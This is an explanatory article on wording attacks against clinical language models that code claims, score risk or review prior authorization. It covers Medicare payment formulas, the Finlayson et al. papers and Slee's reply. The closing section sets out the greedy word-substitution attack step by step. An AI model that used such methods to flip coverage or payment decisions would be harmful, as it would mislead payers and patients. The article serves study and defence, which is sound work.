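# Wording attacks on clinical language models: how substituted terms in patient notes can change coverage and payment decisions

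## How a patient note becomes a payment, and what an adversarial example is

Hospitals, doctors and health insurers in the United States exchange a great deal of text about patients, and software now reads much of it. A clinical language model takes the text of patient records as input and outputs a code, a score, a decision or more text. Hospitals use such models to suggest billing codes, and insurers use them to help decide which treatments to pay for. A wording attack is an attempt to change the model's output by changing the words of a record while the patient stays the same. A 2019 article in *Science* raised the possibility that doctors and hospitals could do this to insurers' software. The question has become more practical since then. Even traditional Medicare, which for decades required advance approval for very few services, began a trial of AI-assisted review called WISeR in 2026.

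The payer is the insurer or public programme that pays for care, and the provider is the doctor or hospital that delivers it. Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people, publishes its formulas and rates, so anyone can calculate how much a change in wording would alter a Medicare payment.

### One hospital stay, from note to payment

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever, a fast heartbeat and pain when urinating. A doctor admits her and treats her with intravenous antibiotics, and she goes home after four days. By then her record holds admission notes, nursing notes, laboratory results and a discharge summary. A medical coder, often using software that suggests codes, reads the record and assigns diagnosis codes, the standard labels for conditions from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD).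 One code identifies the principal diagnosis, the condition chiefly responsible for the admission. The hospital then sends the payer a claim with the codes, dates and charges. It normally sends the notes only if the payer asks for them.

The payer runs the codes through a program called a grouper, which sorts the whole stay into a single diagnosis group. Medicare has 768 of these groups in fiscal 2027, down from 772 the year before, by the count in HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates* (HFMA is the Healthcare Financial Management Association). Each group has a relative weight. Optum's *eDRG 2027 Sample*, from a coding publisher, explains a group as the average resources its patients need, relative to the average for all Medicare patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the calculation in CMS's *Acute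 Inpatient PPS*, and in outline it is one multiplication:

hospital payment ≈ relative weight of the diagnosis group × hospital's base rate

The national base rate for operating costs in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, was $6,752.61, according to the Illinois hospital association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*. Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing table reproduces Medicare's weights for the same year. Multiplying the base rate by the weights for infections like this patient's gives the following amounts.

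| Principal diagnosis | Major complication | Group | Relative weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | No | 690 | 0.8095 | $5,466 |
| Urinary tract infection | Yes | 689 | 1.1603 | $7,835 |
| Sepsis | No | 872 | 1.0233 | $6,910 |
| Sepsis | Yes | 871 | 1.9425 | $13,117 |

A stay for sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection, therefore brings the hospital about $1,444 more than a stay for a urinary infection when there is no major complication, and about $5,282 more when there is one. (Patients who spend more than 96 hours on a ventilator go to a separate and much more expensive sepsis group.)

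Actual payments differ from these amounts. According to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), Medicare adjusts 66 percent of the base rate for local wages where wages are above the national average, and 62 percent elsewhere. In a city with wages 20 percent above average, the base rate rises by about 13 percent, and the gap between the two diagnoses rises with it. Medicare also pays a smaller capital rate and adds money for teaching hospitals and hospitals with many low-income patients. It then subtracts 2 percent from the total under a standing budget cut. The hospital's costs for the stay affect the payment only in extreme cases. In fiscal 2026, those costs had to exceed the payment by $40,397 before Medicare covered most of the excess. For fiscal 2027, HFMA gives a threshold of $49,346.

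The August rule set a base rate of $6,848.98 for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, up 1.43 percent. CMS also recalibrates the weights every year. The *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (CMS, 2026) lists a 29 September correction notice that covers both the rate and weight tables, so the August figure may have changed slightly.

### "Urosepsis" and the price of a word

Suppose the doctor believes this patient's urinary infection has caused sepsis, but no test has identified the organism. Some doctors would write "urosepsis" for this, while others use the word for an ordinary urinary infection.

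The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics, classes "urosepsis" as a nonspecific term. Federal law requires coders to follow these guidelines. The term has no default code and coders may not treat it as a synonym for sepsis, so a coder who meets it must ask the doctor to clarify. If the doctor answers "sepsis due to urinary tract infection", and the sepsis was the reason for admission, the coder puts the sepsis code first and the urinary infection second. Under CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, the specification for fiscal 2027, the grouper then assigns the stay to one of the sepsis groups because sepsis is the principal diagnosis. The patient, her tests and her antibiotics are the same under either wording, and no model is involved. At fiscal 2026 rates, the hospital receives $5,466 if the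 doctor answers "urinary tract infection" and $6,910 if the answer is "sepsis due to urinary tract infection".

The rule for "urosepsis" has also changed over time. Under ICD-9, which US hospitals used until 2015, a coder who found only that word in the record assigned the code for a urinary tract infection, according to *Query Urologist for Urosepsis Clarification Before Coding* from AAPC, a trade body for coders. A doctor who wrote "urosepsis" but meant sepsis unknowingly cost the hospital money. Another change may come in October 2027. Dorich, in *Regulatory Committee Insight*, a column for documentation specialists, describes a proposal to retitle the code A41.9, now "Sepsis, unspecified organism", so that it also covers "impending sepsis". Even the plain phrase leaves some doubt about which of two sepsis codes fits it. *Sepsis due to Urinary Tract Infection (UTI)* (2026), from the American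 Hospital Association's advice column AHA Coding Clinic, addresses a reader's question about this. The choice doesn't affect payment, because both codes lead to the same groups.

A phrase that links two diagnoses can affect payment more than a diagnosis does. If a patient with sepsis also has acute kidney failure, the coder may add the code for severe sepsis only if the record links the kidney failure to the sepsis. When the link is unclear, CMS and NCHS again require the coder to ask the doctor. The severe sepsis code counts as a major complication, so writing "due to" in the discharge summary can move the stay from group 872 to group 871, which pays about $6,200 more.

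Under the guidelines, a doctor's statement that a patient has a condition is enough for the code, and the coder does not check it against clinical criteria. The payer, however, can check. An insurer that finds too little evidence of sepsis in the record may pay the claim at the urinary infection rate. This is a form of downcoding, in which the payer reduces a billed code to a lower-paying one. The opposite abuse, upcoding, is billing a higher-paying code than the care or condition supports. Much of the dispute between hospitals and insurers over sepsis concerns cases where the code is valid but the insurer doubts the diagnosis.

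### Risk scores and plan payments

Diagnosis codes feed a second formula too. Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, receive a monthly payment for each member, and Medicare pays more for members whom it expects to cost more. The expectation takes the form of a risk score, a number computed from a patient's record that predicts cost or harm and can set a payment or trigger a refusal:

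plan payment = base rate × risk score

risk score = demographic coefficient + sum of the condition coefficients

In this example with invented round numbers, the base rate is $1,000 a month and a 74-year-old woman has a demographic coefficient of 0.40. Her diabetes adds 0.15 and her heart failure adds 0.35, so her score is 0.90 and the plan receives $900 a month. If no clinician records the heart failure during the year, her score falls to 0.55 and the payment falls to $550. The plan then loses $4,200 over the following year, even though her heart failure has not improved. In the actual calculation, only the most severe condition in a family of related conditions counts, and certain combinations of conditions add a further amount. Medicare also reduces the scores by at least 5.9 percent because plans record diagnoses more thoroughly than providers in traditional Medicare do.

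The hospital formula assigns each stay to one group, while the plan formula adds up all the diagnoses clinicians recorded in a year. One extra diagnosis at an office visit can therefore raise twelve monthly payments to the plan. A Medicare Advantage insurer gains from a longer list of diagnoses when Medicare pays it, but from a shorter list when it pays a hospital.

### One request for prior authorization

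Under both formulas, payment comes after care. Prior authorization is the payer's approval that a provider must obtain before giving a service, so it can determine whether the patient receives the care at all. It is one kind of coverage decision, which is a payer's decision to pay or refuse to pay for a service, whether before or after the provider gives it.

Suppose a doctor wants a scan of a patient's lower back. The doctor's office sends the payer a request with the patient's records. The payer has a written guideline for such scans, which might require six weeks of treatment without surgery unless certain warning signs are present. A reviewer has to check whether the records meet each criterion, even though the records will rarely use the guideline's wording. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) report in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*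 that the patient files their company, Anterior, handles often run to hundreds of pages, many of them faxed or scanned, with the relevant facts spread over progress notes, imaging reports and referral letters. They add that a guideline can be dozens of pages long, with branching conditions.

Anterior's software prepares both sets of documents, and large language models working within a fixed logical structure compare them. The system recommends either approving the request or escalating it to a human reviewer, and never recommends a denial. In the 7,166 cases that Selvaraj and colleagues examined, licensed nurses then reviewed the same material and made their own decisions, and the study counted the model as wrong wherever it differed from the nurse. This is a company's account of its own product, and other payers may use a different process. The study tested whether error rates differed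 by sex, age, race or income, and most differences were within five percentage points. It compared groups of patients, each described in the words their doctors used, so it did not test how the model would treat one patient described in two ways.

In a system of this design, a wording change could do harm by turning an escalation into an approval, which matters most if the payer doesn't review approvals further. It could also turn an approval into an escalation, which would make the patient wait.

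A model may read the text at three points across the hospital stay and the scan request. Coding software reads it to assign diagnosis codes, either for the provider before the claim goes out or for the payer during an audit. A risk model may read it to predict, for example, readmission or cost. (Medicare's own risk score is a fixed sum over codes, so wording affects that score only through the coding.) A review model reads the text to assess medical necessity, which means whether the patient's condition meets the payer's criteria for the service.

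### What counts as an adversarial example

Research on machine learning has a name for inputs that exploit such a model. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Write x for the original note, f(x) for the model's output and c(x) for the correct answer, and suppose that the model starts out right, so that f(x) = c(x). The attacker looks for an altered note x′ that satisfies three conditions:

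- d(x, x′) ≤ K: the two notes differ by at most K changes, for instance K replaced words
- c(x′) = c(x): the correct answer is the same for both
- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the model's output is different

K is the attacker's budget. Changes to clinical text are usually term substitutions, which replace a word or phrase in a note with another that a reader would take to mean much the same.

Even if an attacker can replace at most three words, a 200-word note with five candidate substitutes for each word has about 165 million variants. Attackers therefore need a way to find the words that most affect the model's output, and their method depends on what they can see of the model.

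A white-box attacker can see inside the model, including its gradients. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how a small change in those numbers would affect the model's error. The attacker can use it to estimate the effect of every possible substitution without running the model on each one, then test the most promising. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include a confidence score, the attacker can delete each word in turn, measure how far the score drops, and first replace the words with the largest effect. For the 200-word note, this takes 200 queries for the ranking and perhaps a few dozen more for the substitutions. A provider dealing with a real payer usually sees only an approval or a refusal, which may take days to arrive. Such an attacker may do better to build a similar model, find a wording that works on it,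 and hope that the same wording works on the payer's model.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong output counts as success, or targeted, where the model must produce a particular output t and the last condition becomes f(x′) = t. Someone attacking a coding model for money needs a targeted attack, because a random wrong code is as likely to lower the payment as to raise it. If a model has only two outputs, such as approve and escalate, the two kinds of attack are the same because only one output can be wrong.

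Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct outputs that the attack changes. If a model codes 80 of 100 notes correctly and an attack changes the output on 20 of those 80, the rate is 25 percent. Robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays the same when its input changes in ways that should not matter.

### Three kinds of change to a note

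Most of the difficulty is in checking the condition c(x′) = c(x). A program can count changed words, but judging whether the correct answer has stayed the same requires knowledge of medicine and coding rules. Changes to clinical notes fall into three kinds.

A meaning-preserving rewording changes neither the clinical facts nor the correct code. Replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" is a simple example. The classification allows many others, because it lists synonyms as well as words that CMS and NCHS say may be present or absent "without affecting the code number". "Acute" is one of these words when it comes before "enteritis" (inflammation of the bowel), but "chronic" is not.

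A code-changing rewording describes the same patient but leads to a different code under the coding rules. Under the HIV guidelines, for example, the record of a patient without symptoms who takes antiretroviral drugs gets one code if it reads "HIV disease" and another if it reads "HIV positive." Replacing "urosepsis" with "sepsis due to urinary tract infection" is also a code-changing rewording, provided that the patient had sepsis.

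A false statement records something untrue about the patient or the care. If the patient had only a bladder infection, the same change from "urosepsis" to "sepsis" is a false statement, and a claim based on it is upcoding. Deleting a single word can also make a statement false. In outpatient care, a coder cannot code a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected" and must code the symptoms instead. If "suspected" is deleted while the doctor is still unsure, the note falsely presents the diagnosis as certain.

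So telling which kind of change someone has made requires knowing the patient and the rule as well as the words. For a coding model, only a rewording that preserves meaning can produce an adversarial example in the strict sense. If a rewording changes which code is correct and the model changes its code to match, it has applied the rules correctly. A model that accepts a false statement has made the same mistake as any coder who trusts the record. For a model that judges medical necessity, however, the correct answer depends on the patient's condition and the payer's criteria. A rewording that rightly changes the billing code may therefore leave the correct coverage decision unchanged, and a model that reverses its decision in that case has made an error.

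The distinction also affects how reliable an experiment is. Researchers who test thousands of notes choose substitutes automatically, from dictionaries or from measures of how similarly people use two words. Most such measures would rate "sepsis" and "urosepsis" as similar, but the coding rules expressly forbid treating them as synonyms. An attack success rate that includes such swaps overstates the model's weakness.

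### MIMIC-III, the usual test material

Patient notes are confidential, so most experiments in this field use MIMIC-III (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a collection that researchers can obtain. It holds the records of more than 40,000 patients who stayed in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology released it in 2016 after removing names and other identifying details. Access is free to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. The collection includes about two million notes, laboratory results, the diagnosis codes that the hospital assigned, and records of which patients died. Researchers can use this data to train a model to predict codes or outcomes from text, and then attack the model.

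MIMIC-III covers only intensive care patients at one hospital, whose doctors share habits of phrasing. Its codes are ICD-9 codes, from when "urosepsis" on its own still meant a urinary tract infection, so a model trained on them learns a rule that no longer holds. The dataset also doesn't include insurers' prior authorization decisions. An attack on a model trained with it can therefore show that wording changes a code or a predicted risk, but any effect on a coverage decision has to be inferred.

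## 2000 to 2019: from shaping records for payers to the proposal of a text attack

American doctors were adjusting records to suit payers long before language models were used to process them. Wynia and colleagues (2000) surveyed 1,124 practising physicians by post in 1998 for *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, and 720 replied. They asked about three ways of getting an insurer to pay for care the doctor thought necessary: exaggerating how ill the patient was, changing the billing diagnosis, and inventing signs or symptoms. Thirty-nine percent of respondents said they had done at least one of these "sometimes" or more often in the previous year. According to Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment*, 28 percent had exaggerated severity, 24 percent had changed a diagnosis and 10 percent had invented a symptom.

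Inventing a symptom or exaggerating severity is a false statement. Changing the billing diagnosis could be a false statement or a code-changing rewording, depending on whether the patient had the second condition. The 39 percent figure is rough because the survey relied on what doctors were willing to admit, and more than a third of the sample did not answer.

The reasons for the practice are clearer. Doctors who used the tactics had 3.67 times the odds of believing that good care now required "gaming the system", and 2.44 times the odds of having had patients ask them to deceive an insurer. Worry about prosecution for fraud made no detectable difference. Of those who used the tactics, 54 percent did so more often than five years earlier, and Wynia and colleagues expected tighter coverage rules to make the practice more common. In a passage that the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP)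 quoted, they suggested that some doctors may regard the practice as a covert form of patient advocacy.

Other adjustments bring the patient no benefit. Insurers pay for anaesthesia partly by the minute, and the anaesthetist reports the minutes. *Comparison of Anesthesia Times and Billing Patterns by Anesthesia Practitioners* (Sun, Dutton and Jena, 2018) examined 6.3 million cases from 4,221 practitioners. If everyone reported exact times, about 20 percent would be multiples of five minutes. The 212 practitioners who rounded most averaged 54 percent. They also reported times 21.5 minutes longer than expected for the type of surgery, the facility and the patient, and the extra time was worth $34 to $98 a case. The 211 practitioners who rounded next most showed no such excess.

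Sun and colleagues could not establish intent and warned against treating the result as proof of fraud. A 75-minute anaesthetic looks normal on any single claim, and the anomaly appears only across hundreds of claims. The same would be true of a provider who regularly chose one wording over another.

### Synonyms against a spam filter

The technical side of the story begins with email. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows how the filter works. Their filter used naive Bayes, a simple method that scores each word separately and adds up the results:

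score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A word that is more common in spam than in legitimate email raises a message's score, and the filter blocks the message if its score passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message is 3 points over the threshold. If "cheap" adds 2.5 points and "inexpensive" adds only 0.5, replacing one with the other removes 2 points. Another swap that removes slightly more than 1 point gets the message through without changing the offer.

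In the synonym experiment, the spammer could replace up to 20 words, each only with a synonym from the lexical database WordNet. Of the 481 spam messages in the test collection, the filter missed 94 before the attack and 408 after it. The spammer had no need to alter the 94 that were already getting through, so the attack succeeded on 314 of the 387 messages that the filter had caught, or 81 percent. A second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues built to anticipate the attack, missed 164. It used information that few real defenders have about which swaps the spammer could make and the penalty for each.

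A spammer can't rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product. A provider has a similar constraint, since the altered note must still support the treatment or the claim, and the provider has to sign it.

### Where false-claims law draws the line

The False Claims Act is the main federal civil law against overcharging the government. It makes anyone liable who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented, a false or fraudulent claim" (PolicyRisk, *Title 31, §3729*). "Knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove a specific intent to defraud (U.S. Code, 2010). In *USA v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated that negligence and innocent mistakes do not create liability. The Act covers claims on federal money, including Medicare and Medicaid,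 while other fraud laws protect commercial insurers.

Liability therefore depends largely on whether the claim is true and what the person knew. A doctor who invents a symptom to get a Medicare patient a scan is at risk even if the patient needs the scan. A meaning-preserving rewording puts nothing false on the claim, even if the writer chose the words to influence software. A code-changing rewording is also truthful if the patient has the condition that the new code describes. Records are harder to judge when every word is true but the selection misleads. The Act's word "fraudulent" leaves room to argue that some of these records break the law too.

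### Motive and opportunity

In April 2018, Finlayson, Kohane and Beam of Harvard Medical School brought the technical and medical histories together in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They argued that medicine might be unusually exposed to adversarial examples because it gives attackers both a motive and an opportunity.

The motive is the size of the payments. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and small differences in coding can be worth millions of dollars to one hospital. The preprint puts the cost of medical fraud at up to $272 billion a year, the top of a range that Sun and colleagues cite, which starts at $82 billion. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would start to require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they paid. Anyone who could influence the algorithm without detection could then influence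 the payments.

They listed features of medicine that would give an attacker an opportunity. Experts often disagree about the right diagnosis, so an attacker can choose borderline cases in which no reviewer could prove tampering. Developers tend to adapt the same few publicly available models, so an attack built on one may work on another. Hospitals also replace software slowly, and most were still using ICD-9, a classification from 1978, as late as 2013. These points apply to text about as well as they do to images. The list also included the standardised way hospitals take medical images, which has no real equivalent in notes because they vary with the writer.

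The experiments were all on images. The team trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of moles. They attacked each classifier in two ways, by changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to see and by adding a visible patch optimised to work on any image. For the black-box versions, they built the attack on a separate model with the same architecture and tried it on the target. The table gives the share of images that each classifier still got right.

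| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Pixel changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Optimised patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control. An ordinary patch did much less damage than an optimised one, so covering part of the picture does not explain the result. However, knowing the target's architecture helped the black-box attacker considerably.

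These results provide little evidence about attacks on notes. An attacker can change a pixel too slightly for anyone to notice, but can only change a word by replacing it with another, which anyone who reads the note will see. The new word therefore has to seem plausible, and its meaning may be wrong for the patient. Finlayson and colleagues noted that the financial incentives were the same for software that reads language, and named altering medical records to evade fraud detectors as a likely use, but they did not test it.

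### The two text examples

A year later, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article published in *Science* on 22 March, addressed a wider audience of doctors, lawyers and regulators as well as computer scientists. It moved insurance claims to the centre of the argument. Payers already used machine learning to process billing codes, and many were beginning to ask for images and text as proof that a claim was valid. The team knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care yet, but they found plenty of cruder behaviour of the same type and cited the 1998 survey and the anaesthesia study as examples.

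One figure in the article shows how attacks might work "without requiring any overtly fraudulent misrepresentation of the data". Two of its examples involve words or codes.

| Input | Before | Result | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a note | History of "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse" | Opioid abuse risk: high | History of "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence" | Opioid abuse risk: low |
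| Codes on a claim | Metabolic syndrome; heart disease; obesity | Reimbursement denied | Hypertension; hypercholesterolemia; hyperglyceridemia; heart disease; obesity | Reimbursement approved |

The rest of the sentence in the note is the same in both versions. On the claim, three codes replace the code for metabolic syndrome, and the codes for heart disease and obesity stay.

Finlayson and colleagues call the opioid algorithm hypothetical, and no model produced the high and low scores in the figure, which only illustrate what could happen. They cite TextBugger, a general method for attacking text classifiers, to support the idea that well-chosen synonyms can fool a classifier. The insurance claim example is based on billing advice, not an experiment. All the attacks the team ran themselves were on images.

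According to the article, insurers had begun to refuse opioid prescriptions on the basis of predicted risk. In its hypothetical example, a doctor is certain that a patient badly needs the drug, knows that the algorithm will refuse it, and can guarantee approval by typing specific phrases or codes into the record. The doctor is acting for the patient, as many in the 1998 survey believed they were.

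### Lumbago and alcohol dependence

Both swaps are weak examples of synonyms. Lumbago is pain in the lower back, so it is narrower than "back pain". ICD-9 coded lumbago as 724.2 and unspecified backache as 724.5, and ICD-10-CM, the current American version, also separates low back pain from back pain with no stated location. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" changes the code and makes the note more precise if the pain is in the lower back, but it makes the note false if the pain is between the shoulder blades.

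The alcohol terms are further apart. ICD-9 put alcohol abuse under 305.0 and alcohol dependence under 303, and ICD-10-CM puts them under F10.1 and F10.2. In DSM-IV, the psychiatric manual of the ICD-9 years, dependence was the more serious diagnosis, and a patient who met its criteria could not also be diagnosed with abuse. Its successor, DSM-5, merged the two in 2013 into a single diagnosis, alcohol use disorder, which is mild if a patient meets two or three of eleven criteria, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more. Psychiatrists had therefore dropped the distinction six years before the *Science* article, but coders kept it and still give a mild disorder the abuse code and a moderate or severe one the dependence code.

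Dependence on alcohol should, if anything, make a doctor more worried about prescribing opioids. A model that lowered its estimate of the risk after reading that term would be making a larger error than one that did so after reading a true synonym. In the notation for adversarial examples, the condition c(x′) = c(x) still holds even though the two phrases differ in meaning, because the correct answer was "high" before the change and is at least as high after it. The example therefore illustrates a model failure, but the edit is not harmless, because unless the patient is dependent on alcohol, the doctor has put a false and more serious diagnosis in the record, where the next doctor will read it.

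The edit would also affect payment. In the risk model behind Medicare Advantage payments for 2026, uncomplicated alcohol dependence raises a patient's risk score, but uncomplicated alcohol abuse does not. A doctor who wrote "dependence" to get past an opioid algorithm could therefore also raise Medicare's monthly payment to the plan. If the diagnosis were untrue, an auditor reviewing the payment would see ordinary upcoding and might never learn about the opioid request. Changing a note to influence one model also changes what every other model and person using the note reads.

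### Metabolic syndrome and its parts

Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes. BC Advantage's *The 2024 ICD-10-CM Updates Include New Codes for Reporting Metabolic Disorders* (2023) gives the National Institutes of Health definition, which requires at least three of five traits: a large waist, high triglycerides, low HDL cholesterol, raised blood pressure and raised fasting glucose. According to the *Science* article, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised providers treating a patient with obesity to leave out the syndrome code, which was likely to lead to a denial, and bill for the specific conditions instead.

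The provider has left out a true code but added no false one, provided the patient has all the conditions listed on the altered claim. For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues place the practice in a moral grey zone. It is also the more realistic of the two examples because it requires no access to a model and no optimisation, only enough experience of denials to guess the rule.

The details are less certain than the principle. The article's citation for the advice leads to a 2005 piece in *Diabetes Care*, not to the Society's website. Coders at the time also disagreed about what insurers were rejecting. In Endocrinology Coding Alert's *Report Metabolic Syndrome, But With Caution* (2004), a coder at a practice in Georgia recalls that insurers were slow to accept the syndrome code when it was new, but says that they now pay on it and that she uses it about 25 times a month. The same article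 attributes denials to providers listing obesity as the main diagnosis. It recommends listing the treated condition first, or the syndrome first, followed by its components. One practice's experience doesn't establish what other insurers did, but it shows that a practice could get paid without omitting the code.

Several of the printed codes are also wrong. The figure labels 401.0 as benign hypertension, but in ICD-9 that code meant malignant hypertension, a dangerous form, and benign hypertension was 401.1, as the AAFP explains in a guide to the hypertension codes. The figure gives hyperglyceridemia as 272.2, but it was 272.1, according to the lookup page *2012 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 272.1*. A provider who copied the figure's numbers onto a claim would have added a false code after all. US claims had also stopped using ICD-9 by 2019, so the whole set was out of date. These errors don't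 damage the argument, which depends on the labels, but they do suggest that nobody had put this claim through a payer's system.

In 2005, doctors disagreed about whether a diagnosis of metabolic syndrome adds anything to the diagnoses of its component conditions. Landers (2005), in the trade paper *American Medical News*, reports that the American Diabetes Association and its European counterpart called the syndrome poorly defined. Some doctors thought it was no more than the sum of its parts, while others valued it as a predictor of diabetes and heart disease. High blood pressure, high triglycerides and obesity alone come close to meeting the definition. If the syndrome is only the sum of its parts, a claim that lists the conditions separately contains all the information in a claim that uses the syndrome code, and in more detail, so a payer that refuses one and accepts the other is reacting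 to the label.

Current practice is to code both metabolic syndrome and obesity. AHA Coding Clinic's *Bariatric Surgery for Morbid Obesity due to Metabolic Syndrome* (2022) cites an ICD-10-CM instruction to report the syndrome and add codes for its manifestations, such as obesity. By that standard, the altered claim is incomplete, though every entry on it is accurate.

Calling this an adversarial example may also be wrong, because the definition requires the model's original decision to have been correct. If the patient was entitled to the care, the denial was the error, and dropping the syndrome code corrected it.

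### A fingerprint for the record

Finlayson and colleagues suggested a defence that could start soon. Regulators could extend the federal quality rules that hospital laboratories already follow, under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, to cover practices that make tampering harder. The article's main example is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file and that changes if even one pixel or letter does. A hospital would compute and store the hash when the camera takes the picture or the scanner finishes. An investigator could later compute the hash of the file that reached the payer's algorithm, and a mismatch would show that someone had changed the file in between.

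In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues conceded that hashing would not stop an attacker who puts an optimised patch on the camera lens. The manipulation is then already in the image at capture, so the hashes match.

With notes, the same gap is much wider. A note is captured when the doctor writes it, and a doctor who wants to influence an algorithm can choose the words then. A hash stored on signing would catch a billing department that altered the text afterwards, but not a doctor who typed "lumbago" in the first place. It would also flag many honest changes, because coding rules sometimes require a coder to ask the doctor to clarify a term, such as "urosepsis", and the clarification changes the record. An investigator would still have to read and judge those amendments, which the hash was supposed to make unnecessary.

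The article treats the timing of any response as an open question. It borrows the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers left many problems for users to solve later. Acting early could produce more resilient systems, but it could also lock medicine into rules based on a mistaken idea of the threat. Finlayson and colleagues did argue against holding back every vulnerable algorithm until it was robust, because patients would lose the benefits in the meantime and robust models were not close. Defences available in 2019 usually made models less accurate, and a defender has to stop every possible attack because a single successful one is enough for the attacker.

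### Slee's case for the workaround

The most direct reply was *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, by the writer Tom Slee, in August 2019. Slee (2019) compares adversarial examples with something much more common, workarounds. A workaround is an input that someone designs to make a model correct an error. In the earlier notation, it starts from f(x) ≠ c(x) and ends in the right output, the reverse of an adversarial example.

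A researcher in a laboratory knows c(x) and can tell the two apart, but Slee argues that in a clinic often nobody knows it. A statistical model can be accurate over thousands of patients without anyone knowing whether it is right about a particular one. A doctor and a fraudster who reword a note are then doing the same thing, and machine learning has no definition that separates them. Slee draws a comparison with welfare caseworkers in Ontario, whose judgement a scoring system had partly replaced. The legal scholar Jennifer Raso found that they learned to enter data in ways that produced the decisions they thought the client's needs and the law required.

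He bases two objections to the *Science* article on this. The first is that hashing and similar controls would block workarounds as well as attacks, and would turn doctors into data-entry staff whom managers judge on accuracy. The second is that treating billing as a security problem, with the provider as the likely attacker, adopts the insurer's point of view. He quotes the 2000 survey paper on the suspicion that some insurers routinely deny claims and then approve them on appeal, knowing that many patients and doctors won't have time to appeal.

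The charge of one-sidedness is fair for the *Science* article but less fair for the earlier preprint, in which Finlayson and colleagues describe an insurer that adds noise to retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. Even this example understates the payer's power, because a payer that runs the model can change the threshold, the criteria or the model itself without tampering with anyone's record. A hash of the note would not detect those changes, so it would restrain only providers.

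Slee is less accurate on timing. He presents procrastination as one of the article's two recommendations, but the article only weighs it and leaves the question open. His argument against delay is still useful. If hospitals and insurers install these systems first and work out supervision later, comparisons between human and machine review will omit the cost of supervision and make the machine look cheaper than it is.

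Slee goes too far, however, in equating workarounds with attacks. It may be hard to decide whether a patient deserved a treatment, but it is often easier to establish whether the note is true, such as whether she reported numbness in her leg. The 10 percent of surveyed doctors who recorded symptoms their patients lacked may all have been correcting bad decisions, but their records were still false. Federal law makes a similar distinction. A rule that forbids false statements but lets doctors choose among true descriptions would preserve much of the discretion Slee wants to protect. It would also permit the metabolic syndrome claim, unless a payer could show that the omission misled it about something that mattered.

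Workarounds have drawbacks that his essay doesn't discuss. They help only the patients whose doctors know which words work. They also hide the model's mistakes from the people who could fix them, because a successful rewording looks like a correct approval, whereas a successful appeal leaves the payer with a record that its system was wrong about a patient. Many doctors don't have time for appeals, which is a reason to make appeals quicker.

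Slee's argument about the hash is stronger where notes are concerned, because the control misses the most likely manipulation and burdens legitimate corrections. Neither side knew how often a truthful change of wording alters the output of a model that reads clinical notes, the figure that would have helped most in deciding whether to act early.

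## 2020 to 2024: the first measured attacks on models that read clinical text

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers began to measure how much changes to medical text alter a model's output. They changed discharge summaries, sentences about drug side effects, exam questions and coded patient histories. They mostly attacked small models that newer ones have since replaced, so the success rates are not estimates for the systems of 2026. Most of the attacks were versions of one search method that other researchers had already tried on film reviews and online comments.

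### The greedy substitution attack

The method has five steps.

1. Delete each word of the note in turn, get the model's score for the shortened note, and rank the words by how far the score falls.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and list possible replacements, usually from a dictionary of synonyms or from words that people use in similar contexts.
3. Discard the candidates that break the grammar, such as a noun in place of a verb, and those that make the note too different from the original by some measure of similarity.
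4. Try the remaining candidates and keep the one that lowers the score most.
5. Stop if the output has flipped. Otherwise move to the next word, until the words or the attacker's budget run out.

If F(x) is the model's score for its current answer on note x, the ranking in step 1 uses

importance of word w = F(x) − F(x without w)

The search is greedy because it takes the best swap available at each step and never goes back. It can miss two swaps that work only together, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust.

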